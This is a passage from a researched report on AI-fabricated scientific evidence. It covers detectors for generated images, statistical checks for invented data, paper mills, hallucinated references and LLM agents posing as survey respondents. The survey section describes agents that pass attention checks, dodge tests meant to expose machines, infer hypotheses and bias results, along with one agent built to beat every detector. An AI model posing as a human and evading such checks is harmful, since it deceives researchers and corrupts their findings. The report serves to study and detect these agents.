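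The type of expertise matters too. Shao and colleagues built a blot generator, GAN-Blot, to test detection methods. They showed 75 of its images to two molecular biologists and a computer-vision researcher who had served on misconduct investigations. These three experts missed 81% of the fakes, and nine image-processing engineers with no knowledge of blots missed 88%. With blots from ControlNet, an older general-purpose image tool, the experts missed about 10% and the engineers nearly half, presumably because the engineers didn't know how lanes and bands ought to look. But the engineers did better than the experts on another generator, whose images had flaws that people who work with image software tend to recognise. Shao and colleagues don't report how many genuine blots either group would have mistaken for fakes.

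People were not much better at spotting synthetic images before the current generators. Pathologists and biologists recognised only about 57% of the synthetic microscope images in *nucleAIzer*, a 2020 paper on software that finds cell nuclei. In 2022 Gu and colleagues had at least ten medical experts rate each of 800 images. The raters were usually sure about everyday photographs, but with scientific images they hesitated and leaned towards "real". Gu and colleagues think the simpler structure of scientific images makes them easier for a model to learn. Raters may also have had less practice with scientific images, since people see far more faces than stained tissue samples.

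### What detectors learn

A detector is a program trained on many images labelled as real or generated to give the generated ones higher scores. It uses regularities in the pixels, such as unusual fine texture or relations between neighbouring pixels that arise when a model enlarges a small internal picture into the final one, and does not check whether an experiment makes sense. These regularities depend on how the generator works, so a detector may learn the traces of one generator and nothing that all generated images share.

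A detector gives each image a score, and the user flags every image that scores above some threshold. Sensitivity is the share of fakes that are flagged, and specificity is the share of genuine images that are not. Raising the threshold improves specificity but worsens sensitivity.

In *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, Gosselin (2025) tested three free web detectors in May 2024 on 48 blots generated with ChatGPT and 48 genuine ones published in journals in 2015, before such generators existed. Is It AI? caught 96% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 46% of the genuine blots. Illuminarty caught 71% and wrongly flagged 58%. Hive Moderation caught 19% and wrongly flagged 12.5%. The detectors' ratings also varied a lot with how much of a blot the picture showed, which has nothing to do with whether it is real.

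In 2026, Luo and colleagues tested two of the tools Gosselin had tested. They scored each tool by the area under the curve, which is the chance that it gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine image, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Is It AI? scored 0.73 on Luo's images, down from 0.90 on Gosselin's blots. Illuminarty was near chance both times. The best tool in Luo's test, AI or Not, scored 0.79. The comparison is rough, because developers update these tools without notice and Luo's fakes were altered versions of real pictures. Still, newer generators probably made the task harder.

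In *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test from 72,965 genuine figures and 150,807 imitations generated by Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5. Nine existing detectors, none of them adapted to scientific figures, correctly identified at least 89% of the genuine figures but only 0.2% to 15% of the imitations.

Hu and colleagues then retrained the detectors on scientific figures. After training on Nano Banana Pro, the detectors caught on average 83% of its fakes, but only 49% of those from GPT-image-1.5. After training on GPT-image-1.5, they caught 88% of its fakes and 26% of Nano Banana Pro's. Training on both helped most detectors, and the best, Effort, averaged 96% accuracy across genuine figures and both sets of fakes. But a journal can't know which generator a forger will use, and a detector trained on two generators may still fail on a third.

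Saving a picture in a common format compresses it, and compression cut Effort's accuracy from 96% to around 70%. Bik told Times Higher Education that published images have usually lost the fine detail that the camera recorded, and that Imagetwin and Proofig "have trouble" with AI images. Hu and colleagues' results may not carry over directly to microscope pictures, since nearly two-thirds of the diagrams whose topics they counted were about machine learning.

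*AEGIS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used images from 25 generators, ranging from charts to stained tissue. The best score for telling real from forged was 79.5%, from a detector called AIDE. About 82% of the images were forged, so a program that called every image forged would have scored higher. AIDE's other scores suggest that it called nearly every image forged. But in the tests by Hu and colleagues, it missed 85% of the fakes and seems to have called nearly everything real. Its verdict on a single unfamiliar figure therefore means very little.

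Zhang and colleagues also tested whether general AI models that accept images could classify an image as genuine, wholly generated or partly altered. People were right 44% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 66% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview 64%, though several other models did worse than people. The models were good at detecting faulty text and handled compression better than the specialised detectors did. But their average accuracy was below 30% on images from four of the 25 generators, and alterations to genuine images were harder to detect than wholly generated images. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

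The blots from GAN-Blot were new to every detector that Shao and colleagues tested. Six general detectors caught between 0 and 31% of them. Effort flagged about 18% of them but also 29–34% of the genuine blots, so a flag from it was, if anything, evidence that a blot was real.

Detectors designed for blots did no better. One separated real from fake blots well on its designers' own images but gave GAN-Blot's images about the same scores as real ones. Shao and colleagues ran another in all 120 of its official configurations, and the median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 49.5%, about chance. They also submitted a small set of images to Imagetwin and Proofig, which publishers use for screening, and neither flagged any as AI-generated. Shao and colleagues plan to release their images so that others can build better detectors, and a detector trained on them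 would presumably catch more.

Nandi and Natarajan (2026), in *Rescind*, present Integscan, software trained to mark the region of a real image that someone has duplicated, spliced in or removed. They trained it on a large collection of artificial alterations and tested it on real cases of duplication from biomedical papers. For images reused between figures, it scored 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the truth, while the best earlier method scored 0.44.

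Integscan did worse on types of image it had not been trained on. When Nandi and Natarajan left one type out of the training and then tested on it, Integscan's F1 score dropped from 79 to between 63 and 72. F1 falls when a detector misses altered areas or marks genuine ones. Nandi and Natarajan report no tests on generators outside the training set or on wholly generated images, which have no altered region to mark.

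Even a perfect detector would not settle whether an image is fraudulent. Jinjin Gu, who led the 2022 study, told Times Higher Education that a genuine photograph may have passed through AI software that removed noise or filled in a small part of the background. The question of whether the whole image is AI-generated then has no clear answer. A photograph edited without AI can still be seriously misleading.

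### How often a flag is right

The probability that a flagged image is fake also depends on how common fakes are among the images checked. Suppose a publisher screens 10,000 figures, 2% of which are fake, with a detector whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It would flag 180 fakes and 980 real figures, so about 16% of the flagged figures would be fake. No detector described above reached 90% on both measures for scientific images from generators it had not been trained on.

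| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake figures | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Genuine figures | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| All figures | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are right, or about 16%. The detector wrongly flags just one genuine figure in ten, but genuine figures outnumber fakes by 49 to 1. In general, if a share *p* of the images is fake, the share of flags that are right is

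sensitivity × *p* ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

A flag still raises the chance that a figure is fake from 2% to 16%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation. A pass lowers the chance to about 0.2%. If the detector still caught 90% of the fakes, it would need a specificity of about 98.2% for half its flags to be right, and 99.8% for nine in ten to be right.

Rossner ran Davydiuk and colleagues' article through Proofig, which missed the generated pictures, though the program's founder, Dror Kolodkin-Gal, got it to flag one figure. Kolodkin-Gal told Chemistry World that the company tunes the program for very few false alarms, to avoid overwhelming editors or accusing authors unfairly, and accepts that it may miss some AI images. This is reasonable for a publisher, but it makes a clean result from such a program weak evidence that an image is real.

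Real detectors do worse than the one in the example. Gosselin calculated that if 10% of blots were fake, at most 19% of the blots flagged by any detector would be fake. If 0.5% of blots were fake, that figure would be about 1%.

Nobody knows the true share, so the 2% is only an assumption. Zhang and colleagues searched Retraction Watch and PubPeer, two places where researchers discuss suspect papers, and found three cases of AI-generated images, two in retracted papers and one still under discussion. They attribute the small number to the difficulty of detecting fakes, not to their rarity. They may be right, but either explanation would produce a small number.

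A second look by a human reviewer may not help. If the reviewers in Luo's study checked the 1,160 flagged figures and performed as they did in the test, they would label 38.5% of both the fakes and the genuine figures as fake, and the share of actual fakes among those they labeled would still be 16%. The second check has to use different evidence, such as the original data.

The calculation changes in a live dispute, where people usually examine one striking image that they already have reasons to doubt. If those reasons put the chance of a fake at 30%, a flag from the same 90% detector would raise it to 79%. That result depends mostly on the earlier reasons for doubt, and people on opposite sides of a dispute will disagree about those.

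### Video and original recordings

The experiments above all used still images. Controlled tests of generated scientific video seem scarce, so most of what we know about video comes from individual cases.

A video has more to check than a photograph because its frames must be consistent with one another and with the way things move. In the fake Avi Loeb videos, for example, the clock never moved. Viewers who know the scale of a scene and the frame rate can also measure speeds. An object dropped from one metre takes about 0.45 seconds to land, or 13 to 14 frames at 30 frames per second. If it takes twice as long, the clip is in slow motion or does not show a real fall on Earth. The Moon has no air, so dust from an impact there, like the one in the fake SpaceX clip, should fly out in arcs and fall back rather than billow like smoke.

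These checks can expose a fake, but they can't show that a video is genuine, and better generators will presumably make fewer mistakes. The checks are weakest when the claim is that something behaves surprisingly, as with the floating samples of LK-99.

Checkers can learn more by comparing a video with the recording it came from. For example, only the original could show exactly what the software had added to the AI-processed film that won Nikon's microscopy contest. This comparison also avoids Gu's problem of deciding whether a partly processed image counts as AI-generated, because checkers can look at whether the original contains each feature that supports the conclusion.

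For microscopes and other instruments, the equivalent is the raw file the machine writes when it takes a measurement. Davydiuk and colleagues want authors to publish these files with their papers. Reeves-McLaren argues that they are hard to forge because they record many settings that have to fit together. At a large X-ray facility, for example, the beam energy, the detector's response and other settings must all match that machine on that date. The argument is plausible, but Reeves-McLaren does not test it with forged files. Gu and colleagues recommended asking for raw images in 2022 partly because models struggled to generate large, detailed pictures, a limitation that may not last.

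Raw files often open only in software licensed to the instrument, as CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter points out, so a reader who obtains one may be unable to view it. Signed provenance records, such as Content Credentials, could automate some of the checking, but only for recordings that carry them. In the first days of a dispute, the person who posted the video may be the only one who has the original. If they refuse to share it, viewers can't tell whether they have a good reason.

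## How easily can research data be invented, and can the invention be detected?

A table of results can't be checked for altered pixels as an image can, so a suspicious reader has to look for numbers that real patients would be unlikely to produce. In a test case from November 2023, the Italian researchers Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, invent a clinical trial of two operations for keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. One operation replaces the full thickness of the cornea and the other only the front layer. According to AiScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023), a reprint of a Nature report, GPT-4 produced records for 300 patients in which the front-layer operation gave better results, as the researchers had requested. A genuine trial with 77 participants had found similar outcomes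 for both.

At Nature's request, the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu examined the records. Many patients' names did not match their recorded sex, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Patients' eyesight before the operation was also unrelated to their eyesight afterwards.

*Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, a post on the blog Science Surf, lists other flaws. The dataset had no missing values, which hardly ever happens in a real trial, and surgeons had apparently performed planned operations at weekends. Wilkinson and Lu were troubled that eyesight before surgery did not correlate with eyesight afterwards, but the blogger did not expect the two to be closely related and so did not count this as a flaw. Checkers need to know the disease to judge which relationships should appear in the data.

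Two years later such fakes were harder to catch. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) used the newer GPT-4o to invent 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. Of 304 statistical tests on the data, 103 (33.9%) showed signs of fabrication. The researchers then produced 12 more datasets designed to withstand the same analysis. Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) showed such signs, and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic. The researchers knew which tests to expect, so an unfamiliar test might have caught more. But real forgers can also look up published tests, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

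Some researchers generate patient records for legitimate reasons, such as when privacy rules restrict access to real ones. For *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity* (November 2026), Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues gave three language models summary figures for patients with hip fractures and had each model produce 1,000 records. One model's averages missed their targets by 0.164 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) and another's by only 0.027. A reader who saw only the averages would have been unlikely to notice anything odd about the second dataset. Momosaki and colleagues warn that such similarity does not make the records clinically valid.

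### What the checks look for

The simplest check needs only arithmetic. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) relies on the fact that whole-number answers must add up to a whole number. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people rated their pain in whole numbers and that the mean was 3.45. That mean is impossible, because a total of 96 gives 96/28 = 3.43 and the next possible total, 97, gives 97/28 = 3.46.

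With 28 people, possible means are 1/28, or about 0.036, apart. Only 28 of the 100 two-digit decimal endings can occur, so a mean with randomly chosen decimals would fail the check about 72% of the time. With 100 people or more, every ending is possible, so the check can't detect a false mean reported to two decimal places.

A mean can fail the GRIM test without fraud. If six of the 28 people had skipped the question, 3.45 would be possible, because 76/22 = 3.45. It would also be possible if each person's score were the average of three questions, because possible means would then be 1/84 apart and 290/84 = 3.45. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes critics misapplying the test on PubPeer and in journal debates. In the journal version of their paper, *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers took 260 recent articles from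 leading psychology journals and could test 71. Of these, 36 contained at least one apparently impossible mean and 16 contained several. It's unlikely that half of these articles were fraudulent, so mistakes and poor reporting presumably explain most of the failures.

The test catches people who invent the means directly. If someone invents all the individual answers and calculates the mean from them, as a language model with a spreadsheet can, the mean will always be possible.

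Other checks concern digits. The last digit of a precise measurement is mostly random, so each digit should appear about equally often, although people who round their readings produce too many zeros and fives. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist who screened trials for the journal *Anaesthesia*, found one trial that reported 32 rates, such as 26 patients out of 100, and all 32 patient counts were even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, that would happen in about one in 4.3 billion such trials.

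Software can detect subtler patterns. In *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, a program trained on digit frequencies distinguished real genetic measurements of tumours from fake ones with near-perfect accuracy. But the researchers made the fakes with three fairly simple methods, none involving a language model. The program may fail on data faked in other ways, as image detectors do on images from unfamiliar generators.

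Randomised trials allow another check, because groups formed by chance should differ a little before treatment starts in characteristics such as age and weight. Statisticians express each difference as a p value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. In a trial with genuine data, about one p value in ten should be above 0.9. If the variables were independent, ten in a row would have a probability of one in ten billion. Variables are rarely independent (taller people tend to be heavier, for example), so the true probability is higher, but groups that match this closely still need explaining. Groups that differ too much are equally suspicious. When Carlisle applied the method to more than 5,000 published trials, over 80 had extreme p values, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Data in dozens of clinical trials may have been ‘deliberately falsified’*.

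Honest mistakes can also produce extreme values. NEJM used this method to screen trials and found that PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, had a p value below 10⁻²¹. The journal retracted the paper, but Carlisle blames deceit for all the false data he had previously detected except in this case.

Wilkinson, who examined the GPT-4 dataset, later led the development of *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025), a checklist that combines many of these methods. It has 21 checks for people who pool the results of trials, including checks for impossible means, implausible differences between groups and recruitment that seems too fast. Testers took a median of 45 minutes per trial, so a sceptic could apply the checklist to a disputed preprint on the day it appears. Wilkinson and colleagues stress that it does not test for fraud, because a checker usually can't rule out honest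 error.

They also expect the list to detect and deter many more fake trials than it helps fraudsters create, partly because many fabricators have assumed that nobody would check. That is plausible for trials already published, but it may not hold for much longer if language models can handle the details.

Passing every check shows only that a dataset is consistent with itself and with what the checkers know about the subject. Only outside records can show that its patients existed. The Science Surf post notes that the invented eye trial would have no entry in a trial registry and no backup data to show an investigating commission. Outside facts also exposed Surgisphere's hospital data in 2020.

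### How much patient-level records help

A published trial typically gives averages for about five characteristics, while the spreadsheet behind it holds hundreds or thousands of values. Carlisle analysed 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020 (*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, 2020). He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet (44%), and in six of the other 373 (2%). He classed 26% of the trials with spreadsheets and 1% of those without as "zombie" trials, meaning that he judged them fatally flawed.

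The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because until 2019 the journal asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious, and afterwards it asked mainly for spreadsheets from seven countries that submitted many trials. He still found false data in 59 of the 137 trials (43%) that came with spreadsheets after the change. The benefit is clearer among the 73 trials with false data, because 61 of them had unremarkable p values for the differences between groups before treatment. A journal that checked only those p values would have missed most of these trials.

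Carlisle counted wrong calculations as "false" data, as well as copied or impossible values, and he concedes that the zombie label reflects his own opinion. He missed repeated runs of numbers in one spreadsheet until the paper's fourth revision. Its authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. In another spreadsheet, with 536 rows and 91 columns, he could see the copied blocks only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. Copying is a natural shortcut for someone faking a large table by hand, but a language model doesn't need it, so his detection rate may not apply to datasets invented today.

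Most authors supply patient-level data when a journal asks for it. Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, followed 68 trials submitted to the same journal in 2023 and 2024, and 59 of the teams (87%) did so. Six teams reported errors in their own manuscripts after the request, and another withdrew its paper without sending anything. Bramley points out that authors seeking acceptance have a reason to cooperate that they don't have when other researchers ask after publication. Readers of a disputed preprint have no such leverage, at least until the authors submit it to a journal that makes the same demand.

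### Survey answers from machines

In online surveys, even honest researchers may collect answers from invented respondents. Researchers often recruit through companies that pay people a dollar or two per questionnaire. To weed out careless respondents, researchers use attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that answers surveys by itself. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built it around OpenAI's o4-mini model. For each run he assigned it an age, sex, education, income, party and home state, and the program kept a memory of its earlier answers so that they stayed consistent. Westwood gave 300 of these invented respondents 20 attention checks each, and they failed ten of the 6,000, a pass rate of 99.8%. They also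 declined 97.7% of the tasks meant to expose a machine, such as quoting the American Constitution exactly.

To save time, Westwood took most of these answers straight from the model instead of having the program fill in web pages. The pass rates therefore show that the answers were convincing, but they are weaker evidence of whether a company watching the program at work would have noticed it. The program also correctly named 75% of American state capitals, which is probably more than ordinary people could.

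The program could distort results even without being told to. In an existing experiment on whether people favour military strikes less when the target is a democracy, it correctly guessed the hypothesis in about 85% of trials. Its support for a strike differed by 34 percentage points between the two versions of the question, compared with 9 points among people in an earlier study. If a tenth of a survey's respondents behaved like this, the measured effect would rise only modestly, from 9 points to 11.5. But if people showed no difference, the same contamination would produce an effect of 3.4 points, which researchers surveying several thousand people could report as a finding. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the program inflated the effect by only 3 points.

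Close polls are easier to distort. In a poll of 1,599 people, a one-point lead amounts to 16 respondents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 biased answers would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls taken before the 2024 presidential election.

Survey researchers objected that Westwood had shown less than his paper's title suggests. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who ask a chatbot for help, people who send an agent through one survey, and agents that hold accounts with a survey company and work without human involvement. Westwood's program completed surveys that he gave it, but it did not have to build up an account history while a company monitored its device and behaviour. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, co-founder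 of the survey company CloudResearch, compared this to the difference between a piggy bank and a bank vault.

The objection is fair, though one of Rothschild's co-authors works for the survey company Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. He posted the part that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse.

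Prolific then funded *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The team flagged 11–16% of responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, as coming from agents, and at most 1% of those from any other platform. The flagged answers were poor, while the chatbots the team tested for comparison did better than people, so the flagged ones probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Westwood told Retraction Watch, in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that outsiders could not verify the claims because Prolific had not released its detection tool.

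*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more open study. The researchers first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people whom they watched in person. Some tests caught almost no agents, and others wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people. Five worked well, including one based on typing patterns. Every commercial agent that worked from simple instructions failed at least one of the five.

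| Respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 100 | 41.0% |

These rates are much higher than Prolific's count, probably because the tests also catch people who paste in text or look up answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted on a page with an open question. The table shows that the choice of platform matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how many respondents were machines.

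Zhang and colleagues also found that the responses flagged as suspect changed a result. On average, MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than people tested in person did (2.33 versus 0.86). Without those responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Surveys with an open link can fare much worse than the platforms. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a September 2025 questionnaire on foot care for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks, and the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. They suspected that AI had written most of them.

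One expert, who knew Zhang's tests and could practise on them, built an agent that beat every test it was designed to evade. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so Zhang and colleagues think such agents are unlikely to be common. But someone who wants to sway a disputed finding need not make a profit, and 200 completed surveys would cost about $1,250. Getting into the sample would be harder, especially where researchers choose the participants themselves. *Public opinion trends in American society* argues that the threat is much smaller in such surveys than in those anyone can join, and that it almost disappears when people are interviewed face to face.

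## How much fabricated research is there, and does it reach disputed subjects?

Paper mills, which produce fake research in bulk for paying customers, have probably put far more synthetic evidence into journals than hoaxers have. Nobody knows how much, because the large counts are of suspected fakes, not proven ones.

### How a paper mill works

Paper mills save effort by using templates. An abstract might report that a certain small RNA molecule makes a certain tumour grow by acting on a certain gene, and the mill can make another paper by changing the three names. It then invents or recycles the results, often by reusing or altering pictures. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) lists other common signs, such as incorrect laboratory reagents and sections that don't fit together.

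A paper mill can also use real data. According to *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, a respected public database gives a paper instant credibility, and anyone in any country can download the data. A group can then compare every variable with every other until a result looks statistically significant.

Next the mill sells places on the author list, so the people named may never have worked together. One Russian mill sold papers to more than 800 scholars in at least 39 countries. Prices can rise with the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite its papers. Demand seems strong in some places. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers,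 writing papers for others or letting others write theirs. That category is broad and may include some colleagues helping one another.

The last step is getting the paper into a journal. Some mills send the same manuscript to several journals at once and wait for one to accept it. Others seem to have help from inside the journal. The large journal PLOS ONE names the editor who handled each paper, so Richardson and colleagues could look for editors who had accepted unusually many papers that were later retracted or publicly criticized, or whose own papers went unusually often to such editors. They found 45, or 0.25% of the journal's editors, who had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of those it later retracted. Some of that concentration follows from how the team picked them, and a careless editor could be flagged too. But 25 of the 45 had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted.

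Brokers connect paper mills with journals. Richardson and colleagues followed the website of an Indian business, the Academic Research and Development Association, which lists journals where it can guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Many institutions use the Scopus database to decide which journals count. When Scopus dropped a group of the listed journals, the business removed them from its site and added new ones. One of the listed journals, on HIV care, published a paper about roasting hazelnuts.

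Mills also seem to place papers in batches. The same team found 2,213 papers linked by duplicated images, and most papers in each cluster had come out at about the same time and with the same few publishers. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213 papers. But after buying another publisher, Hindawi, the publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals in two years.

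### How many cancer papers look like mill products?

The largest measurement comes from cancer research. Scancar and colleagues trained a language model to distinguish 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database had tagged as paper mill products from 2,202 papers they presumed genuine. The model uses only titles and abstracts. It scores each sentence and averages the scores.

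They then ran it on 2,647,471 original cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from around 1% a year in the early 2000s to 15.4% by the early 2020s (26,457 of 171,656 papers). The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022. In 2022, it also flagged more than 10% of papers in the top tenth of journals by impact factor.

The team tested the model on papers it had not seen. In one set of 551, its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 96%. In a second set of 6,194, which included suspect papers collected by volunteer investigators, the figures were 87% and 99%. These error rates allow a rough correction. If a share *p* of all papers comes from mills, the model should flag

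sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

Setting this equal to 9.87% and solving for *p* gives about 7% with the first set of error rates and 10% with the second. For the peak share of 15.4%, the answers are about 13% and 17%. Even at the better specificity, false alarms alone would produce about the 1% seen in the early 2000s, so that figure is compatible with no mill papers in those years.

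The correction assumes the model is as accurate on ordinary cancer papers as on the test papers, and it probably isn't. The genuine papers in the tests came mostly from four elite journals or from Sweden, Finland and Norway, where Retraction Watch had recorded no mill papers. An honest but unremarkable study from a provincial hospital could easily share stock phrases with a mill's template. The model flagged 36% of papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of those from American ones, so it matters a lot whether it has partly learned to recognise how Chinese researchers write English.

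Scancar and colleagues included elite papers from China and 600 highly cited ones from Taiwan among the genuine examples, to reduce the risk that their model would simply flag Chinese authors. They also argue that the model doesn't flag Chinese authors indiscriminately, because 90% of the mill papers it missed came from China. This argument is weak. Papers from China made up 47% of the test papers, and few of the genuine half can have come from there, so roughly nine in ten of the mill papers were probably Chinese. The model would then have missed mostly Chinese papers whether or not it was biased.

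The model also misses some mill papers because it was trained only on papers from known mills. The number of flagged papers fell slightly after 2022. Possible reasons include publishers stopping more mill papers, mills using AI to move to new templates, and the delay before recent papers appear in PubMed, the database the team searched. Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10% of cancer papers come from mills, about 30% of the flagged papers did not come from mills.

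Cancer is also probably worse than most fields. An earlier estimate, which they cite, put the mills' share of biology and medicine at 3%.

### How fast is the output growing?

Richardson and colleagues combined lists compiled by experts into a collection of 32,786 papers, from all fields, suspected of coming from paper mills. The yearly number of these papers had been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retractions and every 15 years for all scientific papers. At those rates, the yearly number of suspected mill papers would grow about a hundredfold in a decade, while the number of all papers would grow 1.6-fold.

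The collection contains only papers that somebody noticed, and more people have been looking in recent years, so some of the growth is probably due to increased detection. The team concedes that fraud on this scale might always have existed. The collection's total must also be too low, since experts agree that most mill papers have never been identified. Reese Richardson, who led the study, estimated in a blog post, *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (2025), that journals will eventually retract only about one in four mill papers.

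### Real data, doubtful findings

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines around 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle, and anyone can download the results. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that used NHANES data to link one factor, such as vitamin D, to one health condition, and found 341. About four a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

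These papers use real people and real measurements, so they are not synthetic evidence in the strict sense. Their weakness is statistical. The latest NHANES survey has more than 700 variables. If none of them were related to depression and someone tested them all at the usual 5% threshold, about 35 would still appear to be. A paper that reported one of those 35 without mentioning the other tests would seem to have found a real link.

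Suchak and colleagues found 28 papers that each linked depression to a different, or nearly different, factor. When they corrected the p values as if one team had run all 28 tests, only 13 of the links remained significant. The correction sorts the p values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by 28 and by 3.93 (the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/28), and divides by its rank. The link with muscle mass, for example, had a p value of 0.008 and ranked 15th, so its corrected value was 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 ÷ 15, or 0.059, which is above the 0.05 threshold.

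This method is strict, and some of the other 15 links may be real. But the 28 includes only published tests. If researchers ran many more and dropped the failures, even 13 is too high. There are also signs that researchers chose their data selectively. Of 14 papers about one blood measure of inflammation, ten used only some of the available survey years. The data ran from 1999 to 2020, but one paper on the measure's link with diabetes used 2003 to 2018 and another used 2017 to 2020.

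Many of the papers also repeat one another. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,465 NHANES papers and found 411 (12%) that tested the same factor against the same condition in the same population as another paper. The number of these redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only about doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same diet-and-lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease.

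Neither study shows who wrote the papers or whether they used AI. Two honest groups can have the same idea, and nearly half of the 411 papers were in groups of only two. But coincidence is unlikely to explain a seventeenfold rise in two years that began just after ChatGPT came out. Two of the 25 single-factor papers from the early period had a lead author in China, compared with 292 of 316 from 2021 on. Suchak and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Chinese incentives to publish or a few small groups producing papers in large numbers. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* describes similar worries beyond NHANES, about formulaic genetic studies based on the UK Biobank, a large British health database.

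### Two audits of references

Hallucinated references are easier to count than fake results, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Even so, two large audits in 2026 produced very different numbers.

Zhao and colleagues drew their 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and the social-science server SSRN) and from PubMed Central. They searched for each title in two scholarly databases and matched 95.1%. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and corrected titles the software had misread, and the team looked for the rest in Google Scholar. Some references always fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only the excess over the level before language models.

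By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. That came to about 12,700 hallucinated references that month. Assuming the trend continued to December, the team estimated 146,932 for all of 2025. The 111 million references span nearly six years, so dividing the 2025 estimate by that total would not give a meaningful rate. Almost two-thirds of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central, where the team checked a random tenth of recent papers and evidently scaled up the result.

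This method can't identify any single reference as hallucinated, but it avoids false accusations over typing errors. Checking references one at a time is unreliable. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checking tools on 104 references. RefChecker caught the most bad references, 32 of 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones.

Some evidence links the excess to AI. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match). Papers with hallucinated references also tend to come from newcomers. On arXiv, their senior authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers.

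Many references carry an identifier, a code that points to a database record. For an audit in The Lancet, Topaz's team compared each reference with the record its identifier led to. If the two didn't match, the team searched four databases for the cited title and classed the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references it could verify. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, but 2,564 of the 2,810 papers had only one or two.

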